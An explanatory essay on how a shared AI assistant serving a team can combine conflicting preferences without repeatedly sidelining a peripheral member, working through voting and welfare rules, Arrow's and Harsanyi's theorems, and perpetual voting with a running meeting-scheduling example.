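# How one AI assistant can serve a whole team without sidelining some of its members

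## One assistant, several people, and how a member can lose out

A shared assistant is a single AI system that acts for all the members of a group. In an office it usually sits in the team's chat, reads what people write there and takes requests from anyone, such as finding a time for a review, working out who should handle a fault, or telling someone what happened while they were on leave. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied a system they call Team Agent, which a large technology company had placed in more than 20 of its teams. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a similar commercial product, in which a single instance of the company's Claude model serves everyone in a channel of the workplace chat program Slack. The alternative is to give each member a personal agent and have the agents deal with one another.

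Members of a team often want different things, and the assistant has to combine their requests into one meeting time, one assignment or one summary. Somebody then gets less than they asked for, as happens in any team. This becomes a problem when the same person gets less every time and nobody has decided that they should.

### What changes with a second principal

A principal is a person on whose behalf an assistant acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), a document on how Anthropic wants its models to behave, separates principals from third parties, whose interests deserve weight but who give the model no instructions. Under the constitution, for example, a model that negotiates for one person should be honest and considerate towards the other side but does not represent the other side's interests.

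An assistant that books meetings for one manager can work the same way. It owes the other invitees courtesy but not a good time slot. A shared assistant owes invitees more than courtesy, because each of them is a principal.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put the change into a formula. With one principal, every possible action *a* has a utility *u(a)*, a number for how well the action serves that person, and the assistant looks for the action with the highest number. With *n* principals, each person has a utility function of their own, and the assistant looks for the permitted action that makes this total as large as possible (in slightly simplified form):

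w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Each weight *w* sets how much one person's satisfaction counts. The word "permitted" refers to rules that apply however high the total is, such as a ban on showing one member another member's private files.

With a single principal, doubling the weight doesn't change which action scores highest. With two, the weights can change the result. Suppose one option gives Ana 9 and Ben 1, while another gives Ana 5 and Ben 6. Equal weights produce totals of 10 and 11, so the second option wins. If Ana counts double, the totals become 19 and 16, and the first option wins. The formula doesn't determine the right weights; Yang and colleagues treat them as something that people specify from outside. Adding the scores together is also a choice, and it allows gains for many people to outweigh a heavy loss for one.

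When an assistant that serves one person is unsure what they want, it can ask, and the answer usually settles what to do. A shared assistant can know exactly what everyone wants and still lack a way to choose between conflicting wishes. It also has to keep track of who said what, and one member may tell it facts that it must not pass on to another.

### Why current language models suit a single user

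Most shared assistants run on large language models, which learn to generate text from large amounts of existing text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant using a chat template, a fixed format that labels each message by role. The usual labels are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the human and "assistant" for the model. There is only one user role, however many people take part, so software that serves a group tends to put everyone's messages under that role and mark the speakers by name inside the text. Yang and colleagues contrast this serialized format with a native one, in which each person would have a separate role. None of the interfaces they tested offered the native format.

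Training follows the same pattern. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations what a good reply looks like, given the conversation so far. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and developers typically combine those judgments into a single number, the reward, which they train the model to increase. A reply that suits four members of a team but causes serious problems for the fifth still receives one score, not a separate score for each person, so the model gets no direct practice in weighing one person's interests against another's.

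Yang and colleagues suspect that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favor assertive wording, the roles that appear most often, or whichever account dominates the conversation. A member who writes rarely and politely would be at a disadvantage in each case. This argument is based on how developers train the models, and only tests can show how far it holds.

Developers give their models some ranking of principals. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, operators (businesses that build products on its models) and the users of those products. Where an operator's goals genuinely conflict with a user's, Claude should lean towards the operator, but not to the point of actively harming the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable framework for how its models follow instructions and resolve conflicts. A ranking by role helps when a business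 and its customer disagree, but when two colleagues are both users, the ranking alone does not put either of them first.

The system around the model is also designed for one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "single-user assumption", under which an assistant's information and authority revolve around one primary person. There may be one owner of the stored memory, one profile of tastes and one set of permissions. When a team adopts such an assistant, the other members use a system designed for somebody else.

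### Three jobs: scheduling, pairing and filtering

Scheduling covers meeting times, shifts and rooms. Team Agent can infer from a chat that people need to meet, look up when they are free and put the meeting in their calendars without being asked. One scenario in *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) is set in a consulting firm, where an AI system allots meeting rooms to employees with different tastes in lighting, seating and atmosphere. It settles clashes by type of meeting, with client consultations first, then team meetings, then brainstorming. An employee who mostly runs brainstorming sessions would do poorly under that order, whatever their tastes.

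Pairing means matching people with tasks or with colleagues. Team Agent adds bugs, or software faults, to a team's shared list and tags people in them. Each tag takes up some of the tagged person's time, but it is also an opportunity. People who get the interesting bugs learn the product and become the ones others turn to, so small assignments can add up to a career advantage.

The third job, filtering, is to decide which messages and views get passed on. A typical request to Team Agent is to summarize what happened in a project chat while someone was away. The assistant then condenses perhaps two hundred messages into ten lines, and those lines are all that the person who was away sees of the discussion.

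Some of the assistant's jobs make it easier than others for a member to notice losing out. Someone with a standing meeting at two in the morning knows it, but someone who never gets a good assignment would have to compare notes with colleagues to find out that this is unusual. Losses from filtering are the hardest to notice. Readers of a summary can't tell that it left out a view they never saw, and the person who held that view may conclude that the others read it and disagreed.

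### Peripheral members and quiet marginalization

A peripheral member is someone who has little influence on the group's decisions because of their hours, location, status, language or small amount of recorded activity. Part-timers, new hires, contractors and engineers who write slowly in a third language can all be peripheral. The term describes a person's position in a particular team, not their ability or character, so someone who is peripheral in one team may be central in another.

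Quiet marginalization is a pattern of losses for one member that nobody chose and that no single decision reveals. A manager deliberately keeping someone out of meetings is a different problem, because someone is to blame. In another scenario from Lee and colleagues, a care home robot settles clashes between residents in alphabetical order of their names. In an office with that rule, Young would lose every clash with Adams, even though nobody wished Young any harm and each decision on its own seems a fair enough way to break a tie.

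Only a count over time can show whether one member keeps losing out. If a coin toss decided every conflict between members, a single loss would mean nothing, but a given person would lose ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. Somebody has to keep a separate count for each member, because the team's average can look excellent even when one person's results are very poor.

A member can arrive in this position by at least five routes:

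1. The majority outvotes the member every time. Four people who keep the same office hours want much the same slots each week, so a fifth on another continent can lose even though the assistant knows everyone's wishes and counts them equally.
2. The member's input comes late or never comes. Chen and colleagues describe scheduling agents that committed to a plan before they had established when everyone was available, and group itineraries that omitted individual preferences.
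3. The assistant has little recorded activity to learn from. Claude Tag builds up its picture of the work as it follows a channel, and a person who joined last week, or who settles most things by phone, leaves few traces there.
4. The member has less authority than the others. Yang and colleagues warn that an assistant which goes by seniority alone risks reinforcing existing differences in power, and *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups whose final decisions mostly matched what senior members wanted.
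5. A summary leaves the member out. Their objection drops from the digest, and if the assistant later works from the digest instead of the full discussion, the omission carries over into its next decision.

These routes need different fixes. A fairer way of combining wishes may help someone whom the majority keeps outvoting, but it won't help someone whose wishes never reached the assistant. Some protections also conflict with each other. Team Agent's developers kept private conversations with the agent out of its group context to protect confidentiality, so a member who mentions a childcare problem only in a private message could find that the group's plan doesn't account for it.

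An assistant may be right to defer to authority, for example by putting a director's deadline ahead of an intern's preference. But teams seldom spell out who has authority over what. One employee whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing".

### The example of Eli

Four members of a team work in the same office, and the fifth, Eli, lives in a distant time zone. The team needs a weekly meeting, and the shared assistant has found three possible slots. Each person has scored each slot out of 10, with higher scores for slots that suit them better.

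| Slot | Each of the four colleagues | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 10 |

Which slot should the assistant book, and should it book the same one every week?

A table like this is a preference profile, a list of what every member wants in one decision. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the profile into one group choice. The profile doesn't determine which rule to use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) makes the general point that even when people state their ratings in full, the choice can still be open, because established rules may select different options from the same numbers.

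Moving from slot A to slot B lowers each colleague's score by 2 points and raises Eli's by 5. Moving on to slot C lowers each colleague's score by another 3 points and raises Eli's by another 4. Whether four small losses outweigh one larger gain is a question about fairness, which can't be settled by collecting more data about the five people.

The example makes the assistant's task easier in several ways. The assistant has a score from everyone, including Eli, but in a real team Eli might have answered after the others had settled on slot A. The example also assumes that each score is honest, although a member who knew the rule might exaggerate. Finally, it treats Eli's 6 and a colleague's 6 as the same amount of satisfaction, which nobody can check directly.

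### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists start from a table like this one and can prove that a rule protects every member in every possible profile, or that no rule can have two desirable properties at once. But proofs hold only under their assumptions, and they cannot show whether people have such scores in mind or would accept the result.

Researchers test language models by repeatedly presenting them with invented conflicts among team members under identical conditions. These tests are good at showing what a given model does when people disagree. However, the people are often simulated, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic scenarios and personas cannot capture the full range of organizational norms or the consequences of real use. The results also describe particular models at one point in time, and developers replace models quickly.

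Experiments with people can establish cause and effect because researchers randomly assign each group a kind of assistant. But Qadri and colleagues observe that the teams in such studies are often strangers who meet for a short, bounded task. A one-hour session can show how a group treats a lone dissenter, but not how that person behaves after losing out on forty Mondays.

Workplace records, such as rosters and assignment logs, cover long periods and decisions with real consequences for workers, so they can show who repeatedly loses out. But they seldom include what each worker would have preferred, and the software that assigned the work may be far simpler than a language model. If a firm introduced the software without a comparison group, other changes at the firm may explain the results.

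Reports from deployments come closest to the situation of a real team sharing an assistant. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, all at one company whose staff were already keen on new AI tools. They relied on what users told them and did not measure changes in behavior. Such interviews are better at revealing frictions that people noticed than losses that they didn't, including losses they never heard about.

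## Rules for combining preferences in a single decision

The assistant must book Eli's meeting using five people's scores for three slots. Voting theorists, economists and designers of recommendation systems have proposed many rules for such a choice. Some select slot A, which the four office colleagues like best, and others select slot B, which everybody finds acceptable. None of the rules described here selects slot C, Eli's favorite.

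### How each rule treats Eli's meeting

Majority rule compares the slots two at a time and favors the one that more people rank higher. Slot A beats both B and C by four votes to one.

The Borda count uses each person's whole ranking. With three slots, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. A collects 8 points, B collects 5 and C collects 2, so A wins again. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Borda count as one way to merge the ranked lists of AI agents that represent different parties, such as travelers and hotel owners.

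Majority rule and the Borda count use only the order of each person's preferences. Eli's ranking would be the same whether slot A fell at three in the morning or merely cut into lunch.

The sum rule adds up the scores, which gives 37 for A, 34 for B and 26 for C. It also selects A, but it responds to how much people mind. If each colleague had scored B at 8 instead of 7, B would have won with 38, while majority and Borda would still have selected A.

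The worst-off rule picks the slot whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 1, 6 and 4, so B wins. Masthoff calls this rule "least misery" in *Group modeling*, a study of how a television could choose programs for several viewers. PolyLens, a film recommender, used it on the assumption that a small group is as happy as its least happy member.

Leximin breaks ties in the worst-off rule. If two options leave the worst-off person equally well off, it compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Suppose Eli scored a fourth slot at 6 and everyone else scored it at 8. The worst-off rule can't separate it from B, because the lowest score is 6 in both. Leximin selects the new slot because its next-lowest score is 8 and B's is 7. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, notes that the philosopher John Rawls favored this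 version when a more specific principle was needed.

The Nash rule multiplies the scores, which gives 6,561 for A, 14,406 for B and 2,560 for C, so B wins. Multiplication favors evenly spread scores. In Masthoff's running example, two of the video clips have the same total of 26 from three viewers. One has scores of 10, 7 and 9, and the other has 9, 9 and 8. They tie under the sum rule, but the second clip wins under the Nash rule, with a product of 648 against 630.

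"Average without misery", another rule that Masthoff describes, removes every option that anyone scores below some threshold, then selects the highest average among the rest. With a threshold of 4, Eli's score of 1 removes slot A, and B wins with an average of 6.8 against 5.2 for C. But somebody has to choose the threshold. Any whole number from 2 to 6 leads to slot B, a threshold of 1 keeps slot A as an option, and a threshold of 7 removes every slot.

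| Rule | A | B | C | Selects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (votes against A or for it, head to head) | beats both, 4–1 | loses to A | loses to both | A | Rankings |
| Borda count | 8 | 5 | 2 | A | Rankings |
| Sum | 37 | 34 | 26 | A | Points worth the same to everyone |
| Worst-off, leximin | 1 | 6 | 4 | B | Levels that are comparable between people |
| Nash | 6,561 | 14,406 | 2,560 | B | A meaningful zero for each person |
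| Average without misery (threshold 4) | removed | 6.8 | 5.2 | B | Comparable points and a common threshold |

### What the scores have to mean

The last column matters because people use rating scales differently. In Masthoff's illustration, a 7 from Pete, who is always negative, may be higher praise than a 9 from Tim, who likes everything.

Suppose one of Eli's points stands for as much satisfaction as two of a colleague's. Doubling Eli's scores to correct for this changes the totals to 38, 40 and 36, so the sum rule now selects B. Adding 5 to each of Eli's scores raises every total by 5 and leaves the choice unchanged. The sum rule's choice therefore depends on the unit of each person's scale but not on where the scale starts.

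The worst-off rule depends heavily on the starting point. If Eli's scores understated how contented Eli is, and the true scores were 9, 14 and 18 on the colleagues' scale, the lowest scores at the three slots would be 9, 7 and 4. The rule would switch to slot A, because Eli would no longer be the worst-off person at B.

The Nash rule avoids one of these problems. Doubling one person's scores doubles every product, so the winner stays the same. But adding 5 to each of Eli's scores changes the products to 39,366, 26,411 and 3,840, and A wins. The rule makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning for each person, such as having no meeting. In John Nash's bargaining theory, zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree.

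One remedy is to rescale the scores so that each person's least favorite slot gets 0 and their favorite gets 1. For Eli's team, the sum rule then gives 4 for A, about 2.96 for B and 1 for C. A's lead grows because rescaling stretches the colleagues' narrow range of scores more than Eli's wide one. Rescaling treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, which is wrong if Eli has more to lose.

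Keeney's *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* shows that building a group score from individual utilities requires an explicit comparison between people, and considers who should make it. A developer whose assistant adds up raw scores has already made that comparison, perhaps without noticing.

### Arrow's theorem: the limits of rankings

One way to avoid comparing people's satisfaction is to use only rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

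1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

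Majority rule does not always produce a consistent group ranking. Suppose three people rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

The Borda count fails the fifth condition. The encyclopedia gives an example with four options, where each voter's first choice gets four points and their last gets one. One voter ranks them ABCD and two rank them BACD, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The first voter prefers A, so they get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard later showed how widespread this weakness is among voting rules.

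Eli can lose even when the problem in Arrow's theorem does not arise. Suppose the slots run from A to C in order of time, and each member has a favorite and likes slots less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and preferences of this shape, majority rule always gives a consistent ranking. The top choice is the favorite of the median voter, the one with as many people's favorites on one side as on the other. In Eli's team that voter is one of the four colleagues, so Eli loses. Arrow's conditions allow the same person to lose every time, although they exclude a person who always wins.

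The usual reply to the theorem is that rankings contain too little information. If people grade the options from a common list, such as "good" or "poor", a group can choose by median grade and meet suitably reworded versions of all five conditions. This makes the group's choices consistent but doesn't help Eli, since the median scores are 9, 7 and 4. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to numerical utilities and found that the impossibility remains unless those utilities can be compared between people. A team that replaces rankings with scores to escape Arrow's result therefore still faces the problem of Pete and Tim.

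### Harsanyi's theorem: the case for adding

The best argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it through choices between gambles.

A utility, in this theory, is a number that represents how a person ranks risky prospects. If Eli's scores of 1, 6 and 10 are utilities, slot B lies five-ninths of the way from A to C, so Eli would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with about a 56% chance of C and a 44% chance of A.

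The theorem has three main premises. The first is that each individual evaluates risky prospects according to expected utility theory, so a prospect's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the evaluation for the group as a whole follows the same theory. The third is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

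Gustafsson and Kowalczyk divide fruit between two people. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In a shared lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In a one-winner lottery, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they want while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of success in either lottery, so neither lottery is better for Ann or for Bob. By the third premise, the two lotteries are equally good overall. Writing V for the overall value of an outcome, this means:

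½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob)

If V(neither) is zero, the value of satisfying both people equals the value of satisfying only Ann plus that of satisfying only Bob. When Bob's fruit stays the same, the overall evaluation must follow Ann's, so V(only Ann) is Ann's utility multiplied by some constant. The same goes for Bob. The result is a weighted sum, which Yang and colleagues use for an assistant with several principals.

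The theorem shows that weights exist but not what they should be. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle assumes that levels of well-being can be compared between people.

Critics can object to the coin-toss step. The shared lottery always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the one-winner lottery always leaves one of them with a coconut. Anyone who minds a person being left out has a reason to prefer the shared lottery, even though Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two before the toss. Some philosophers therefore accept the third premise when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky.

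The best-known reply is Sen's, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that he thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. Suppose the scores in Eli's table measure well-being, and the correct utility is the square root of each score. The totals become 13.00 for A, 13.03 for B and 11.16 for C, so slot B wins narrowly. The rule still adds up utilities, as the theorem requires, but a gain in well-being now counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism.

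Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi against this criticism. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk summarize the defense, what counts as a quantity of well-being may be indeterminate, and attitudes to risk offer a plausible way to define it. Even if the defense succeeds, it supports adding up utilities derived from people's choices between gambles, so it gives no particular support to adding up the numbers that five people type into a scheduling form.

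### Permanent losers under the sum rule

Masthoff objects that under additive or multiplicative rules, one viewer might always lose out because their taste is in the minority, and that this is more likely in larger groups. In Eli's example, adding a few colleagues changes the result even though nobody's scores change. If Eli had only one such colleague, the sum rule would select slot C, the best for Eli. With two it would select B, and with three or more it selects A, the worst for Eli.

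The Nash rule protects Eli for longer as the team grows, selecting B with one to seven such colleagues, but it switches to A with eight. Only the worst-off rule and average without misery (with a suitable threshold) protect Eli at any team size.

In a single week, slot A is a reasonable choice because it gives the team the highest total satisfaction, and someone has to have the bad slot. But the sum rule doesn't account for past weeks, so the same scores lead to the same slot every time. Even if Eli's score for A falls as the bad meetings pile up, it can fall only from 1 to 0 on the 0-to-10 scale, and A would still win by 36 to 34.

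### Objections to the worst-off rule

The worst-off rule can impose large losses on many people for a small gain to one. Suppose the team must choose between two slots. Four people score the first slot at 10 and Eli scores it at 5, while all five score the second at 6. The worst-off rule selects the second slot, so Eli gains one point and the others lose sixteen between them. The sum rule selects the first slot by 45 to 30, and so does the Nash rule, by 50,000 to 7,776.

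Economists raised this objection against Rawls, who had argued that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit the worst-off. Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer, but Harsanyi thinks common sense favors the patient who would recover fully.

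Arrow's *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) makes a similar objection. Under the worst-off rule, any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to someone better off, provided the loss doesn't push that person below the worst-off. Rawls thought such trade-offs would not arise in practice, because the fortunes of the better-off and the worst-off rise together in an actual society. Arrow answered that if this were so, the worst-off rule and the sum rule would recommend the same policies, leaving nothing to argue about. When a team schedules a meeting, however, the two rules clearly give different recommendations.

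In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separates the worst-off rule as a standard of fairness from the same rule as a guide to personal risk. That distinction answers another of Harsanyi's examples, in which a person turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash, but not the antibiotic case, which is about dividing something between two people. The theory's scope is more relevant to a shared assistant. Arrow notes that Rawls meant his principles for choosing a society's institutions, not for making each separate allocation, so a team can't justify using the worst-off rule for every meeting simply by citing Rawls.

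The rule also rewards exaggeration. Eli prefers slot C. If Eli falsely scores B at 3 instead of 6, the lowest scores for A, B and C become 1, 3 and 4, and C wins. The same false score works under average without misery with a threshold of 4, because it removes B as well as A. Eli can also manipulate the sum rule by raising the score for B from 6 to 10, which gives B a total of 38 and a win over A. Under the Nash rule, a zero acts as a veto. By scoring A at 0 and B at 1, Eli gets slot C, with a product of 2,560 against 2,401 for B. If the scale starts at 1, this fails because A's product can't fall below 6,561.

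A member can gain this kind of control just by honestly giving every slot a low score, because that person will nearly always be the worst-off and the group will follow their preferences. Masthoff warns that under least misery, something will never be shown if one person dislikes it, even if everybody else really wants to see it. Rescaling the scores helps with habitual pessimists, but it can also hide real hardship. Masthoff points out that someone who rates the chosen programs at 2 and all the others at 1 is not fully satisfied, even though the chosen programs are the best available to them.

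These objections apply more to using the worst-off rule alone than to protecting the worst-off at all. A modest threshold protects Eli from slot A without requiring the team to give up sixteen points for one. It still relies on honest reports, and someone has to justify where the threshold is set.

### Weights for seniority and expertise

A team can also keep the sum rule and change the weights. Slot B overtakes A if Eli's scores count more than 1.6 times as much as each colleague's, and C overtakes B if they count more than three times as much. Weights can also work against Eli. If one of the four colleagues is the manager, whose scores count double, A's lead over B grows from 3 points to 5.

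Unequal weights violate anonymity, the requirement that swapping two people's scores leaves the result unchanged. Masthoff thinks this can be defensible, for example when it is somebody's birthday. Weights don't have to favor people with higher status. INTRIGUE, a system that recommended sights to groups of tourists, gave extra weight to children and disabled people. The strategy Masthoff calls "most respected person" is at the other extreme, following one person's ratings and using everyone else's only to break ties.

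Weights don't work the same way under other rules. Doubling the manager's scores doesn't change the decision under the Nash rule, where a weight has to be an exponent. Under the worst-off rule, doubling them makes the manager appear better off, so the manager gets less protection.

Expertise is a good reason to give more weight to someone's judgment about facts, but not to their personal preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats combining factual judgments and combining preferences as separate problems. If an engineer knows that slot A clashes with the weekly software release, that knowledge should count for more than a colleague's guess, but it is no reason to give the engineer's dislike of early mornings extra weight.

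Seniority works similarly. A director may have the authority to decide that a client must attend, which limits the available slots. This constraint is easier to justify, and easier for Eli to see and question, than hidden extra weight on all the director's preferences.

### Why a constraint is not a low score

Suppose Eli gave slot A a 1 because it falls when the nursery closes and nobody else can collect Eli's child. Even if Eli gave it a 0, A would beat B by 36 to 34 under the sum rule, so Eli can't block A by scoring. If the assistant removes A before applying any rule, B wins by majority, Borda count and sum. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, this means removing A from the set of permitted actions rather than lowering its utility.

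The main reason to treat constraints this way is that people can trade preferences but not constraints. Eli might accept an inconvenient slot this week in return for a good one next week, but however convenient a meeting is for colleagues, someone still has to get the child home. A person who keeps the Sabbath could physically join a call on Friday night but may be unwilling to trade the observance for better slots. Rawls gave liberty a similar priority. As Arrow describes it, no amount of material goods compensates for losing it.

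With constraints, the assistant also doesn't have to compare how strongly people feel. It can act on "I can't attend after five" without knowing whether Eli's rating of 6 means the same as a colleague's 6, because the statement is about one person. For the same reason, it should ignore seniority and treat an intern's nursery closing time the same as a director's.

Vetoes have to be narrow, however. Gibbard studied arrangements in which every member of some group can stop an option from being ranked above one they strictly prefer. If all five people in Eli's team had that power, the three slots would tie, because Eli ranks them in the reverse order of everyone else. Sen showed that even a limited right to decide personal matters for oneself can conflict with following the group's unanimous preferences.

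When people can veto an option without giving anything up, they are also tempted to present preferences as constraints. If Eli declares both A and B impossible, the team meets at C. A team can reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance which grounds qualify, such as care duties, religious observance and medical appointments. Asking for proof would expose private matters, so limiting the hours each person can block may be better than inspecting their reasons. The limit has to leave room for people with several real constraints, who are often the peripheral members it should protect.

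When the constraints remove every slot, no aggregation rule can help, and the assistant should tell the team instead of quietly overriding the constraint of whoever is least likely to complain. The team can then look for new options, such as a shorter meeting at another hour or a written discussion that Eli can join the next morning.

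## Fairness over many decisions

The sum rule doesn't take past weeks into account, so an assistant following it can book slot A for Eli's team all year. Adding up the scores over ten weeks shows how much Eli loses this way and what other plans would offer.

### Ten weeks of Eli's meeting

| Ten-week plan | Eli | Each colleague | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every week | 10 | 90 | 370 |
| B every week | 60 | 70 | 340 |
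| A eight times, C twice | 28 | 80 | 348 |
| A six times, B four times | 30 | 82 | 358 |
| A three times, B seven times | 45 | 76 | 349 |

Applying the sum rule to ten-week totals doesn't help Eli. One week's choice doesn't affect the scores in another, so the plan with the largest total repeats the best single week's choice ten times.

The Nash rule selects B in any single week, but when it multiplies ten-week totals, it selects three weeks of A and seven of B. Starting from B every week, moving one meeting to A takes Eli from 60 to 55, a loss of about 8%. It also takes each of his four colleagues from 70 to 72, and together their gains would raise the product by about 12%, which outweighs Eli's loss. A fourth swap would take Eli from 45 to 40, a loss of 11%, which slightly outweighs the colleagues' gains.

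If the five members take turns choosing, they get eight weeks of A and two of C. All five would be better off with six weeks of A and four of B, even though taking turns sounds fair. When they take turns, each person gets their favorite in some weeks, but nobody looks for a slot that suits everyone fairly well.

All these totals work only if a good week can make up for a bad one. That isn't true of constraints such as a nursery's closing time, so the assistant should still remove impossible slots before it counts anything.

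### Giving more weight to members who have lost

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) proposed voting rules that take past decisions into account. Members mark each option as acceptable or not, and the votes of those who have often lost count for more than the votes of those who have often won. In Lackner's example, five friends eat out every week, and three prefer French food while two prefer Indian. A majority vote would choose French food every time, but Lackner considers it fair to choose French 60% of the time and Indian 40%.

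One version gives each member a weight of 1/(1 + past wins), where a win is a decision the member approved of. Suppose each of Eli's colleagues approves only slot A, Eli approves only slot C, and ties go to A.

| Week | Each colleague's weight | Support for A | Support for C (Eli's weight) | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | A (tie) |
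| 5 | 1/5 | 0.8 | 1 | C |
| 6 | 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| 7 | 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.5 | A |
| 8 | 1/7 | 0.57 | 0.5 | A |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A (tie) |
| 10 | 1/9 | 0.44 | 0.5 | C |

Eli makes up a fifth of the team and gets a fifth of the meetings.

Now suppose that everyone also marks B as acceptable. B then has the weight of all five members, while A and C each have the weight of only some, so B wins every week. Eli's ten-week total rises from 28 to 60, and each colleague's falls from 80 to 70, although nobody's preferences have changed. Asking members which slot they want therefore leads to a different schedule than asking which slots they could live with. If the assistant converts scores into approvals, the schedule also depends on the cutoff. If it counts 6 or more as approval, everyone approves B. If it counts 7 or more, Eli no longer approves B, and the team is back to eight weeks of A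 and two of C.

Approvals also don't show how much people care, so the assistant can't use them to find the plan with six weeks of A and four of B. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends this kind of fairness to rankings, which have the same limitation.

### Long losing streaks

The rule in the table has a weakness that doesn't show up in ten weeks of constant conflict. Suppose Eli spends twelve weeks visiting the office, and all five members approve the same slot each week. Each member collects twelve wins, so each member's weight falls to 1/13. When Eli flies home and the old conflict returns, the colleagues' combined weight takes much longer to fall below Eli's, and slot A wins 40 weeks in a row instead of the four it would have won without the visit.

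Lackner proved that this rule puts no limit on the length of a losing streak, or "dry spell". *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) showed that the same is true of any rule whose weights depend only on how many times members have won, or only on how many times they have lost. Rules that count only losses also fail to give groups a proportional share, even when each member's preferences stay the same from week to week.

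One remedy is to add 1 to a member's weight after each loss and reset it to 1 after a win. Under this rule, which Lackner calls Perpetual Reset, nobody in a team of five can lose more than seven times in a row. But the rule does not always give groups their proportional share.

Perpetual Consensus, another of Lackner's rules, limits streaks, is proportional in these simple cases and isn't affected by unanimous decisions. Every week each member gains 1 unit of weight, and the winners together give up as many units as the team has members. If all five agree, each gains 1 and gives up 1, so Eli's visit to the office wouldn't change anyone's weight. If the four colleagues win, they give up 1.25 each. If Eli wins alone, Eli gives up all 5 and has no say for the next two weeks. In the original example, Eli gets slot C in weeks 3 and 8. The limit on streaks is looser than under Perpetual Reset,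 since it grows with the square of the team's size.

Lackner also ran 10,000 simulations in which 20 voters, split into groups of 14 and 6, made 20 decisions. A different rule, Perpetual Quota, did best on both measures of fairness, even though it doesn't limit how long a voter's losing streak can last. A rule that does well on average can therefore be very unfair to one person. The simulated voters were points on a plane that approved nearby options, so the results don't show how a real team would react.

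No rule can prevent frequent losses when people never agree. If one person will eat only pizza and another only curry, one of them must lose at least half the time. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) bases its guarantee on how often small groups of members have no option they all accept. If such conflicts are rare enough, a rule can keep every member's losses to a fraction of all decisions that shrinks as decisions accumulate.

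Always siding with whoever has lost most is not such a rule. Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a case in which this policy leaves somebody losing about half of all decisions, even though any two members conflict at most once. It works better to multiply a member's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1 after each loss, then choose the option that adds the least to the total weight. For Eli's team, this suggests that finding more slots like B may matter as much as choosing the right formula.

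### Guaranteed shares for individuals

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies what a group can promise each member when it makes many decisions that affect everyone. A member's proportional share is the total they would get by deciding everything alone, divided by the number of members. Eli would get 100 points in total by choosing C every week, so Eli's share is 20. Each colleague's share is 18.

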